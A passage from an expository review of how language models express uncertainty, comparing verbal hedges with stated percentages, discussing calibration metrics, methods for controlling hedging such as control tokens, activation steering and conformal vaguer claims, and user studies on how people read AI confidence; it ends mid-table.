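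The top row is hard to believe as a measure of hedging. The base version of Qwen3 0.6B has had no training in following instructions, and the confidence it states in numbers separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Yet its "hedges" separate them better than GPT-4.1's do. The judge's low marks for badly formatted replies probably explain much of this.

The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, may also have responded to the explanation itself. It gets 78.7% of these questions right, so it can often notice when a small model's reasoning has gone wrong. The data don't show whether a low mark was for a bad argument or for a hedge.

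Tao and colleagues tested their judge on sentences such as "Amanda believes it is highly likely that their boss owns a blue car", with 13 different hedges, and it put the hedges in a sensible order. Nobody could know whether these statements were true, so the judge's own knowledge could not affect the result, whereas on exam questions it can. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the test was small and that the judge's reliability on other tasks is unclear.

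The hedges' lead nearly vanishes among stronger models. Among models with an accuracy above 75%, numbers had the higher AUROC more often than hedges did, and hedges usually had the lower ECE, but rarely by more than 0.02. So most of the hedges' average advantage comes from the weaker models, whose replies gave the judge the most to react to besides hedging. Scorers also dropped 17% of replies on average because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence, and they dropped the most from the weakest models.

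A judge's marks also depend on its instructions. In tests by Tao, Yeh and colleagues, changing the prompt cut the typical error of GPT-5 mini from 19.6 points out of 100 to 13.9. If such errors are unrelated to whether the answer is right, a 14-point error adds about 0.02 to the Brier score of the hedges, nearly six times the average increase from having only five levels. If the errors reflect the judge's own opinion of the answer, they can improve the score instead. We can't tell which has happened from the average error alone.

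Some developers use language models to build the phrase map. For *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a list of hedges, and three small models rated sentences containing them. The researchers then fitted a distribution to the ratings for each hedge, as Wang and colleagues had done with survey data. Each hedge had up to 180 ratings, but these were not independent opinions because they came from only three models. Two of the three were versions of Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, and models from both families did badly when Petridis and colleagues had them turn numbers into phrases and back.

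### A fixed map puts numbers ahead

Numbers scored better than hedges in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, in which Jiayi Wang and Xu-Yao Zhang compared 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini. Each model answered 500 questions from each of three open-ended datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the conversational CoQA. The models chose their hedges from a set list, and a fixed map from an earlier study converted each phrase to a probability. The table shows averages over all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

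| | ECE, one reply | AUROC, one reply | ECE, five replies combined | AUROC, five replies combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.235 | 0.722 | 0.121 | 0.808 |
| Two guesses, a number for each | 0.210 | 0.746 | 0.119 | 0.820 |
| Several guesses, numbers adding up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.771 | 0.086 | 0.825 |
| Phrase | 0.254 | 0.698 | 0.146 | 0.790 |

Phrases came last in every column, which Wang and Zhang take as a sign that uncertainty in natural language is hard to convert into reliable numbers. However, in the closest comparison, between the phrase and the single number, the gaps for one reply are only 0.019 in ECE and 0.023 in AUROC. The third row's much larger lead comes from making the model weigh several answers against each other, which a prompt could also do with phrases.

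The fixed map may account for some of the gap in ECE. Single numbers had the lower ECE on all three datasets with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini, but phrases had the lower ECE in four of six cases with the two Qwen models. One map can't suit models that use the same phrases differently, and fitting a map to each model would probably have reduced the error, as it did in 2023.

The map is a weaker explanation for the AUROC results, because AUROC depends only on the order of the phrases. Single numbers had the higher AUROC in 9 of the 12 cases. This is the better evidence for numbers, although a short list of phrases also forces many answers into ties.

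The two prompts also led to different answers, which complicates any comparison of calibration. On CoQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 92.4% of questions correctly when it had to state its confidence as a number and 83.2% when it had to use a phrase. Its ECE was 0.065 with numbers and 0.149 with phrases. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 99% with numbers and 98% with phrases. In that case, the model sounded about equally sure in both formats, and phrases look worse because more of the answers were wrong.

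The study that favoured hedges used a judge that could be influenced by the quality of an answer, and the study that favoured numbers used a map that couldn't adapt to any model. Their questions also differed, and neither result shows that one format is better in general.

### What happens to refusals

A model told to hedge also refuses more often, so the way refusals are scored can decide which format does better. Tao, Yeh and colleagues excluded refusals from ECE but counted them in AUROC with a confidence of 0.

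A model that answers 80 questions and gets 50 right, with confidence unrelated to correctness, has an AUROC of 0.5. If it refuses another 20 questions, the scorer counts these as wrong answers with a confidence of 0. The model then has 50 wrong answers, 20 of which rank below every right one, so its AUROC rises to 0.7. The gain would be the same even if the model could have answered all 20 correctly.

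Counting refusals this way makes sense if a refusal is a statement of very low confidence. But it mixes two skills, knowing when to refuse and expressing confidence in the answers given. A format that leads to more refusals can then score higher on AUROC even if the stated confidence in the answers the reader sees is uninformative.

### How grouping changes the error

ECE also depends on how the scorer groups answers, and the effect is largest when a model uses only a few levels of confidence. Suppose a model writes "likely" on 100 answers and gets 62 right, and "very likely" on another 100 and gets 89 right. The map converts "likely" to 0.72. The table shows the ECE if it converts "very likely" to 0.79 or to 0.81.

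| Groups | "Very likely" = 0.79 | "Very likely" = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal ranges | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Ten equal ranges | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Twenty equal ranges | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| One group per phrase | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With ten ranges and the lower value, both phrases fall between 0.7 and 0.8. Their average confidence is 0.755, the same as their accuracy (151 of 200 answers are right). Overconfidence in one phrase cancels underconfidence in the other, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Raising "very likely" by two points puts it in the next range, and the errors reappear. The Brier score, which doesn't use ranges, changes only from 0.177 to 0.175. The AUROC is 0.68 in both cases.

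Numbers can have the same problem, since prompted models mostly write multiples of five. An answer marked "80%" is exactly on the border between two of the usual ten ranges, and which range it is counted in depends on a detail of the scorer's code.

Giving each phrase its own group solves the problem for hedges but creates another for numbers. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test, because a small group of answers rarely has exactly the expected accuracy. With 200 answers spread evenly over five phrases, chance alone gives an ECE of about 0.05. If the same 200 answers are spread over 100 different percentages, the ECE is about 0.07 when they are grouped into ten ranges and about 0.23 when each percentage has its own group.

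A common alternative is to make groups with equal numbers of answers. Tao and colleagues repeated their 80-model comparison this way and got similar results, which is reassuring about their judge's scores. But the method doesn't work well when half the answers carry the same phrase, because the scorer must either split those answers between groups or accept groups of unequal size.

### What a fair comparison would report

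A fair comparison would use one fixed set of answers, so that differences in accuracy could not affect the result. For each answer, the researchers would ask the model for a percentage and, in a separate reply, for a hedge, so the model could not base one on the other. Comparisons of fine-tuned models would need the same control, since training can change the answers as well as the confidence.

A fair comparison would include scores for each format as written and after an equal correction. Both corrections should be fitted on the same held-out answers, using one value per phrase for hedges and isotonic regression for percentages, then tested on a second dataset to see whether they carry over. For hedges as written, the map from phrases to probabilities should come from people, because that score estimates how a reader would interpret the words. The score under a fitted map shows how much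 information a developer could recover from them. Eikema and colleagues based both their training phrases and their judge's scale on the averages pooled by Vogel and colleagues. Chaudhry and colleagues also used one map both to produce hedges and to score them, so the two sets of scores have the same limit.

If the judge is a language model, the researchers should hide the answer from it, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did. They could also delete the hedges from the replies and run the judge again. If AUROC hardly falls, the judge was using something other than the hedges.

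The results should include AUROC and the Brier score as well as ECE, with the grouping stated and margins of error from resampling the questions. They should also include the number of refusals in each format, and AUROC with and without those refusals.

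## How can a dialogue agent be made to hedge by a chosen amount?

Fine-tuning a model on hedged answers fixes its way of hedging. A developer who later wants a medical assistant to sound more cautious than a quiz app has to change the labels or the phrase map and train again. Alternatively, one component can estimate how likely an answer is to be right and another can word the answer to match, so the developer can adjust either one separately.

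### A calibrator and control tokens

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, built an early system of this kind around BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. BlenderBot was good at small talk but answered only 4.8% of trivia questions correctly. When asked whether a kilogram of feathers or of stone is heavier, it could reply, "Feathers, because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material."

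Crowd workers sorted BlenderBot's replies by wording into three levels (admits not knowing, expresses doubt, sounds confident) and set aside replies that ignored the question. The two lower levels were hard to tell apart. The chatbot had to write at least 20 tokens, so it couldn't just say "I don't know" and tended to add a related fact. All three workers agreed on the level for only 44% of replies, though at least two agreed on 98%.

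The system has three trained parts.

1. **The calibrator** is a small network that reads the question, the chatbot's answer and the chatbot's internal representations of both, and outputs the probability that the answer is right. It trained on 50,000 trivia questions, with an answer counted as right if it contained an accepted name.
2. **The first fine-tuning stage** teaches the chatbot to obey a control token, a special marker in the input that asks for one of the three levels of confidence. Mielke and colleagues took 25,000 trivia questions, labelled each of the chatbot's own replies with its level, and trained the chatbot to produce that reply given the question and the token. They dropped the wrong replies, which at the chatbot's accuracy must have left little more than a thousand examples, and repeated some of the rest to keep a realistic mix of levels.
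3. **The second fine-tuning stage** teaches it to keep its answer. The input now also contains the original reply and a content token, "same" or "different". The target is the reply that the first-stage model gives for the requested level. The content token is "same" if the original and the new reply are both right, and "different" if only one is. Pairs with two wrong replies were no use, because there are many ways to be wrong and they may not match.

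In use, the chatbot answers, the calibrator scores the answer, and the score determines the confidence token. Given that token and the "same" token, the fine-tuned model then rewrites the answer.

The calibrator's ECE of 0.018 does not show that it can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a forecaster who said "4.8%" about every answer would have an ECE near zero. The logarithmic penalty is more informative. It was 0.165 for the calibrator and about 0.193 for that constant forecaster, so the calibrator had some ability to tell which answers were right, but not a great deal. A version that never saw the answer scored 0.180, so the question alone accounts for a little under half of the improvement. A separate small model that read only the words scored 0.164.

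The confidence tokens worked well. Human judges rated 96% of the replies written with the "confident" token as confident, and about 99% of those written with either of the other tokens as not confident. The second stage also helped preserve correct answers. When made to sound sure, the model still correctly answered 88% of the questions that the original chatbot had answered correctly, compared with 57% after the first stage alone.

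Mielke and colleagues used 1,000 test questions to choose the cut-offs for the calibrator's score that made confident replies right most often. The cut-off for a confident reply was 0.375. The chosen cut-offs never produced the "don't know" token, so the finished system had two settings. The table gives the human judgements on the other 3,793 questions. Its middle rows are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

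| | Original chatbot | With calibrator and tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Confident replies | 1,062 | 72 |
| Share of those that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| Confident and right | about 145 | 28 |
| Confident and wrong | about 917 | 44 |
| Replies that ignored the question | 91 | 7 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 4.8% | 5.1% |

The system eliminated about 870 confident errors, but it also lost roughly four-fifths of the replies that were both confident and right. That was worthwhile for a chatbot that is so often wrong. But replies that sound sure still mislead people when only 39% of them are right, and a better result would have required a chatbot that could answer more questions correctly.

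The content token did not fully separate wording from content. When asked how many von Trapp children are in *The Sound of Music*, the original chatbot said it wasn't sure and named the wrong author for the book. With any of the three confidence tokens, it said eight (the film has seven), and with the "confident" token it added that they included Sally Field and Johnny Depp. The "don't know" and "doubt" tokens produced identical sentences. Using the "confident" token on every question also raised accuracy from 4.8% to 7.7%, perhaps because a confident reply has to give an answer.

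### Rewriting with retrieved hedges

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* replaces the control tokens with a continuous scale, without fine-tuning. It uses a list of hedges, each with a beta distribution fitted to ratings from three small language models. Suppose the model answers the Opera House question 20 times and gives 1973 in 14 of them.

1. A language model groups the answers by meaning, and the method keeps one from the largest group. The group sizes give the confidence a distribution, here Beta(14, 6), which has a mean of 0.70.
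2. Platt scaling corrects the mean, using a curve fitted to answers whose correctness is known:

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr)$$

Here logit(μ) is ln(μ/(1 − μ)) and σ is its inverse. If the model is overconfident and the fit gives *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, then 0.70 becomes 0.60. The distribution's two parameters still add up to 20, so it becomes about Beta(12.1, 7.9).
3. The method picks the 30 hedges whose means are closest to 0.60, and from these the five whose whole curves are closest. The distance between two curves is how far probability would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. Comparing whole curves separates hedges that have the same mean but differ in how much readers agree on them.
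4. A second model, GPT-OSS-20B, rewrites the answer. It gets the original sentence, the five hedges with their curves, and an instruction to change the tone but not the meaning.

The estimate in the first step can also come from token probabilities or from how sure the original answer sounded. The group sizes worked best, but they require 20 answers to every question.

The researchers tested five open models, from Mistral 7B to Gemma 4 31B, on exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They fitted the correction on 30% of each dataset and tested on the rest. They used the version of ECE that spreads each answer over the bins according to its distribution. The figures are averages over the five models, using group sizes as the estimate.

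| | ECE: ordinary answer | ECE: told to hedge | ECE: rewritten | AUROC: ordinary answer | AUROC: told to hedge | AUROC: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.206 | 0.180 | 0.104 | 0.513 | 0.565 | 0.636 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.131 | 0.498 | 0.521 | 0.588 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.369 | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0.610 | 0.627 | 0.664 |

Telling the models to hedge did little, but the rewriting cut the ECE by about half. Much of that drop came from sounding less sure overall. The models were right on 56% of the SQuAD questions, while their ordinary answers sounded 84% sure. The AUROC, which a general lowering of confidence can't improve, rose to only 0.59–0.66. The estimate itself had an AUROC of about 0.65 on each dataset, so the rewriter had little more information to convey.

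The correction also depends on the subject. It lowered the ECE on SQuAD by 31% when fitted on MMLU and by 59% when fitted on SQuAD itself.

The confidence perceived in the rewritten answers closely followed the requested confidence, with a rank correlation above 0.9. This is the most useful result for a developer who wants to choose the amount of hedging. The match was much weaker when the rewriter received only the two parameters of the beta distribution, without the list of hedges. Language models are evidently better at using a given hedge than at turning a distribution into words.

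But no people read the rewritten answers. The three models that judged them had also rated the hedges, so the correlation shows that the method can produce answers that those models rate at the intended confidence. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings on a benchmark from Tao, Yeh and colleagues, though the models' prompt included human ratings from the same researchers as a guide.

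The method made some results worse on the researchers' other main measure, faithfulness divergence. This measures how much a reader would have to revise their view on learning whether the answer is right, with more weight given to the revision if readers agree on what the wording means. It does not take the model's own uncertainty into account. For GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU, the divergence rose from 0.58 to 1.33 when the estimate came from token probabilities, although the ECE fell slightly.

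### Steering a direction inside the model

A developer with access to a model's activations can change how uncertain the model sounds without a rewriter. Activations are the numbers that represent each token at each layer of the model. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the difference in activations between questions that a model answers tentatively and questions that it answers firmly.

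They prompted the model to express uncertainty, had a larger model score how uncertain each answer sounded, and kept the questions at the two extremes. At each layer they averaged the activations on the last token of the question for each set, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction **r**. While the model writes its answer, they add a multiple of it to the activations *h*:

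$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}$$

A positive α made the answers sound less certain and a negative α made them sound more certain, and the effect grew with the size of α. This held for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of factual questions. A direction found on one set also worked on the others. But the same α had much less effect on Qwen than on the other two models, which Ji and colleagues attribute to Qwen's larger activations.

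To choose α for each answer, they sample several answers, group them by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. In the Opera House example, 14 answers fall in one group and 6 in another, so the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. It would be zero if all 20 agreed. They rescale the entropy, subtract a measure of how uncertain the model already sounds, and use the difference as α, up to a maximum. If the difference is negative, α is zero, so the method can only add doubt. They also steer only the answers that a detector flags as probably wrong. The detector, which combines the two kinds of uncertainty, had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80.

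The table shows how steering changed the answers, averaged over the three question sets. "Hedged and wrong" is the difference between two published rates. It starts at about zero because the models hardly ever hedged before steering.

| | Confident and wrong | Hedged and wrong | Refused | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 32.4% | about 0 | 19.1% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 22.3% | 3.4% | 27.9% | 46.4% |
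| Mistral 7B, before | 46.9% | about 0 | 7.8% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B, after | 29.1% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 48.1% | about 0 | 16.2% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 34.6% | 8.5% | 22.1% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before | 29.7% | about 0 | 6.1% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after | 23.5% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 62.9% |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, and the models lost only one or two points of accuracy. Ji and colleagues present the method as an alternative to refusing, but for Llama 8B and Mistral, only about a third of the drop in confident errors came from hedged answers, and nearly all the rest came from refusals. Pushing a model towards doubt seems to make it answer "I don't know" in many cases where a hedge such as "I think it was 1973" was intended. Mazzaccara and colleagues also got some "I don't know" answers when they boosted the features behind hedging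 in Qwen3-4B.

A control experiment on Llama 8B weakens the result on TriviaQA. When Ji and colleagues pushed the activations in random directions, confident errors fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the direction they had found. That direction did much better than random ones on Natural Questions (26.2% against 35.2%) and PopQA (21.6% against 28.8%). Part of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the activations in any direction on answers the model was unsure of.

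Sampling several answers is slow, so they also trained probes, simple linear models that predict both kinds of uncertainty from the activations on the last token of the question. With these, Llama's rate of confident errors was 28.5% on Natural Questions and 29.7% on PopQA, which is worse than with sampling but better than with no steering. As with BlenderBot, the question alone gives some indication of whether the answer will be right. All the tests used questions with short answers, and a paragraph-long answer would need different amounts of hedging in different places.

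### Asking for it in the system prompt

Many developers can't access a model's activations and don't want to run a second model. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tried to get faithful hedges with a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts from a template. The best type of prompt describes the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges.

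They scored faithfulness as Yona and colleagues did in 2024, giving equal weight to ten ranges of the model's own confidence. The table shows results on PopQA with the prompts that GPT-4o wrote. The prompts for the middle column gave the examples of hedges but didn't mention sensing uncertainty.

| | Simply told to hedge | Prompt with hedges only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
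| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Liu and colleagues call the part of the prompt about self-knowledge crucial, but in the table the examples of hedges seem to account for most of the improvement for three of the four models, and about half of it for Gemini. No score exceeds 0.75, which a model could get by making every answer sound 50% certain. The prompts may have taught the models to hedge more without teaching them which answers to hedge. That would fit the 2026 experiment on hedge markers, where a similar prompt pushed the values of a model's different hedges closer together.

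In a comparison with the simple instruction to hedge, annotators preferred the answers written under the new prompts 83% of the time, and accuracy stayed about the same. But this preference doesn't show whether the annotators inferred the right probability from the answers.

They also claim that methods for calibrating confidence to correctness can damage faithfulness. Two of the three methods they tried, one based on token probabilities and one on prompting the model to reflect on facts, lowered scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. These figures are hard to interpret. If a model's answers cover all ten ranges of confidence, the score can't fall below 0.2 however badly the model hedges, because an answer held with 50% confidence is never off by more than half. A score of 0.10 means either that some ranges were empty or that the calibration method changed how they measured confidence. The third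 method, temperature scaling, raised the score in eight of the 16 cases and lowered it in five.

A prompt like this doesn't let the developer choose how much the model hedges. The model estimates its confidence and words it in one pass, and the developer can only make the instruction stronger or weaker. Liu and colleagues fault Mielke's approach for depending on internal representations that are often inaccessible. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since the calibrator that read only the words did just as well. The control tokens do require fine-tuning, however.

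### Making the claim vaguer

All of these methods keep the claim and change how sure it sounds. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) instead makes the claim less specific and states it without a hedge. For example, a model that leans towards Los Angeles as the largest US city, but isn't sure, would say that the largest US city is on the coast. This is true, since New York is also on the coast.

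The idea comes from the philosophy of possible worlds, in which a claim corresponds to the set of situations where it would be true. A less specific claim covers more situations, so it is less likely to be false. "I don't know" is the least specific answer because it rules out no situations.

Suppose a model answers the Opera House question 20 times, giving 1973 in 12 answers, 1972 in four, 1971 in two and 1959 in two. The method starts with the most common answer and adds the others one at a time, closest in meaning first, even if a more distant one is more common. A language model then writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it.

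| Answers in the set | Share of samples | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 60% | It opened in 1973. |
| 1973, 1972 | 80% | It opened in 1972 or 1973. |
| 1973, 1972, 1971 | 90% | It opened in the early 1970s. |
| All four | 100% | It opened in the second half of the 20th century. |

The developer controls hedging through the share of samples that the set must cover. Jiang and colleagues choose this share with a statistical procedure called learn-then-test. The developer decides what share of false claims is acceptable and tries a coverage setting on questions with known answers. A hypothesis test then checks whether the true share of false claims could still be above that limit.

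Suppose the limit on false claims is 20%, and one setting produces 80 false claims on 500 questions, or 16%. If the true rate were 20%, a count that low would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The more cautious bound that Jiang and colleagues use gives about 4%, so the setting passes a test at the 5% level. It would fail with 90 false claims. Trying several settings requires a stricter test, because one of them may pass by luck.

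The guarantee covers the average over questions like those in the test, not any single claim, and a developer who moves from trivia to law has to repeat the procedure. The procedure's strength is that nobody has to decide what probability "likely" stands for. A judge can mark "the early 1970s" as true or false, but would need a phrase map to score "probably 1973".

The weak point is the step where a language model writes the claim. One researcher checked 53 examples by hand, listing the sampled answers that each claim allowed. Of the answers the claims allowed, 81% were in the intended sets, and the claims allowed 91% of the intended answers. Some claims were therefore vaguer than planned and others more specific. The researchers had to present the answers to the model as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes, because it otherwise tended to leave out the false ones.

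In the experiments in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, vaguer answers were more often true on both SimpleQA and Natural Questions. On a hard set of questions, a model with 7 billion parameters became more factual than GPT-4o by answering less specifically. This is fair evidence that a model can trade specificity for factuality, but it is a poor comparison of the two models because GPT-4o could also have given vaguer answers. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to do the rewriting directly, so users can ask for more specific or safer claims without the sampling.

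When the model gives a less specific answer, the reader loses its guess. "Possibly Los Angeles" gives the reader a name to look up, while "a coastal city" may be too vague to act on and doesn't show that the model was unsure. The loss is small for dates and quantities, which have natural ranges.

### What each method needs and changes

| Method | What it needs | What a developer can change later | Effect on the answer |
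|---|---|---|---|
| Control tokens | Fine-tuning, and many marked answers for the calibrator | The level for each reply, the cut-off, the calibrator | Some answers change, although 88% of right ones stay right |
| Retrieved hedges | 20 answers per question, some marked answers, a second model | The correction, the list of hedges, the source of the estimate | The rewriter has instructions to keep the meaning |
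| Steering | The model's activations, and repeated answers or probes | The strength, for each answer | Many answers turn into refusals |
| System prompt | Nothing beyond the prompt | The wording of the prompt, but not the level for an answer | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Vaguer claims | Repeated answers and some marked ones, or a trained rewriter | The tolerated share of false claims | The claim becomes less specific by design |

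The methods that sample answers miss misconceptions that the model repeats consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all 20 samples, the entropy is zero and steering adds no doubt. The method that makes claims vaguer also leaves the answer unchanged, because a set containing only that answer already covers every sample. If there are too many misconceptions of this kind, no setting will pass the test. Retrieved hedges handle them a little better, because the correction learns from marked answers and can lower the confidence of unanimous answers as a group. A calibrator like Mielke's could in principle identify the wrong answers within that group, since it learns from whether answers were right rather than whether they agree.

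The parts can also be combined. For example, the calibrator's estimate could select retrieved hedges or set the steering strength. A developer could then replace a poor estimate without changing the method that words the hedge.

Using percentages would remove the need for most of the steps involved in wording a hedge. Once a developer has a corrected estimate of 0.60, a line of code can put "Confidence: 60%" after the answer. This needs no rewriter, list of hedges or judge, and it can't turn the answer into a refusal. If the developer later improves the correction, only the number changes.

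## How do users read percentages and hedges?

Putting "Confidence: 60%" or "It is quite likely" after an answer is useful only if it changes what the user does with the answer. Researchers who test this measure three outcomes. Inferred probability is how likely the user thinks the answer is to be right. Reliance is whether the user acts on the answer or checks it. Selective reliance is whether the user relies on right answers more often than on wrong ones.

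A percentage or hedge can make users think an answer is less likely to be right, and rely on it less, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and users accept 80% of them whether they are right or wrong. A developer then puts "I'm not sure, but" in front of every answer, and users accept only half. The number of wrong answers they act on falls from 32 to 20, but the number of right ones also falls from 48 to 30. For users to become more selective, the hedge has to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and users have to respond to it.

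### Words for speaking, numbers for listening

Psychologists compared percentages and verbal hedges decades before chatbots. Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, described a "preference paradox" in which people tend to prefer words when they give a probability and numbers when they receive one.

Speakers find words easier to come up with than numbers, and some may like that nobody can hold them to "likely" as firmly as to 70%. Research suggests that words don't especially help people who are bad with numbers, and that these people can benefit from numbers too, but many speakers believe words are kinder to them. Listeners want numbers most when a decision matters. A developer choosing a format for a chatbot is in the speaker's position, and could be tempted for the same reasons to choose hedges that users don't want.

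People may not do best with the format they prefer. *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments* (1993) had people judge probabilities in words or in numbers, and their scores were almost identical in the two formats. They were more overconfident when using words, and they used the middle of the scale more with numbers.

People made more consistent decisions with words than with numbers in an experiment by González-Vallejo and Wallsten (1992), *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal*. Six analysts estimated the chances of certain events in both words and numbers, and 60 other people used the estimates to choose between lotteries on those events and to bid on them. People in such experiments often choose one lottery but bid more for the other, and these participants did so significantly less often when the estimates were in words. But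 a person can choose and bid consistently while misreading "likely", so the result doesn't show that words informed them better.

The format also affects how people judge the speaker afterwards. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that using numbers made forecasters more credible only when a low-probability forecast turned out wrong, although earlier research had suggested a broader benefit. Forecasters who called an event "unlikely" lost more credibility when it happened than those who gave a low percentage. When the event didn't happen, those who used words were judged more credible. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

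Their second experiment suggests why. Words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and numbers did the opposite. For example, people's advice on the migraine treatment changed with the phrase even though the implied probability didn't. A user who reads "it's doubtful that" may take it as advice to drop the answer, whatever probability the phrase map assigns to it.

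### Printing the range next to the word

A speaker can also give both a hedge and a percentage. The IPCC's climate reports define their hedges in a table, but it does little to help readers. David Budescu and colleagues tested a version that prints the range in the sentence every time, as in "likely (66–100%)". In a comparison covering 24 countries, the numbers people assigned to the phrases were closer to the intended ones with this version than with the word alone.

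The range doesn't reliably prevent misunderstanding, though, partly because a wide range leaves readers many numbers to choose from. Suppose that readers who see a range for the Sydney Opera House answer, which is right 72% of the time, pick their numbers evenly from it. The table shows how much the reading adds to the best possible Brier score.

| What the reader sees | How readers take it | Extra Brier score |
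|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | As in the University of Illinois survey | 0.013 |
| "Likely (66–100%)" | Evenly from 66% to 100% | 0.022 |
| "Quite likely (70–80%)" | Evenly from 70% to 80% | 0.002 |
| "72%" | As 72% | 0 |

For this answer, the IPCC's range would mislead readers more than the word alone, because it leads people to think of 90% or more. A narrow range removes most of the error. Climate scientists often can't justify a narrow range, but a model with a corrected estimate could give one, and the word would then add little beyond tone.

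### What people infer from a chatbot's confidence

The largest experiment with AI answers is by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*. They showed 5,151 US adults, all regular users of AI chatbots, a screenshot of one question and the chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Participants saw one of six designs:

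- the answer alone
- a label under the answer, "high" or "low" confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons plus a sentence in the answer, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" or a warning that few sources say the same

The confidence shown to participants did not depend on whether the answer was right. They rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence 3.62. This difference is small, given that one of the low markers was "30%", which means the answer is probably wrong. It is about the same as the difference between right answers (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62), which participants had to tell apart themselves.

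The four confidence designs did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the answers were. Trust was lowest with percentages and highest with labels, followed by source icons, but these gaps were only 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. Lower trust isn't a fault in itself, since many of the answers were wrong. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between designs disappeared, and its correctness changed trust by almost two standard deviations.

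Warren and colleagues found that trust fell further after a wrong answer stated with high confidence than after one stated with low confidence, and they suggest that chatbots should err on the side of caution. Trust may have fallen further with high confidence partly because it started higher. The effects were small, perhaps because people looked at one screenshot and had no decision to make, which gave them little reason to weigh the confidence.

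The experiment is a weak test of numbers against natural language because the design with a confidence sentence also showed source icons, and its sentences described how much other sources agreed, not how sure the model was. None of the designs combined a word and a percentage.

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high". But the users disagreed about what the percentage measures. Some took it as the chance that the answer is right, some as the share of the answer that is accurate, and some as the share that comes from the cited source. Several switched between these readings during the interview. One assumed that a very confident chatbot must have double-checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

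A percentage shows how confident the model claims to be, but not what that confidence applies to. After five paragraphs on a medical treatment, "85%" could mean that the whole answer is probably right or that about one sentence in seven is wrong, and a user should check the answer differently in each case. For a one-line answer about the Opera House, the two readings are nearly the same. Developers could prevent the ambiguity by adding a few words, such as "85% likely to be correct".

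In the same study's survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, about 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health questions. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways respondents checked answers. They mostly searched online or looked at the sources.

Most chatbot answers don't state a confidence, so people infer one from the explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's estimates of whether answers were right with the model's internal confidence. The internal confidence had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than people's estimates for every model, on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, people mainly overestimated the models' accuracy, and much of the error came from answers that people rated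 highly but that were often wrong.

Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, even when the answers were no more accurate. This may be why training against a simulated listener also changed how much detail models gave. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. So hedged explanations can help people judge whether an answer is right, if the model's internal confidence is informative.

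### When people rely on a hedge

Researchers can only measure reliance by making people choose. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on AI answers that opened with different phrases. Some of the many phrases it tested are listed below.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
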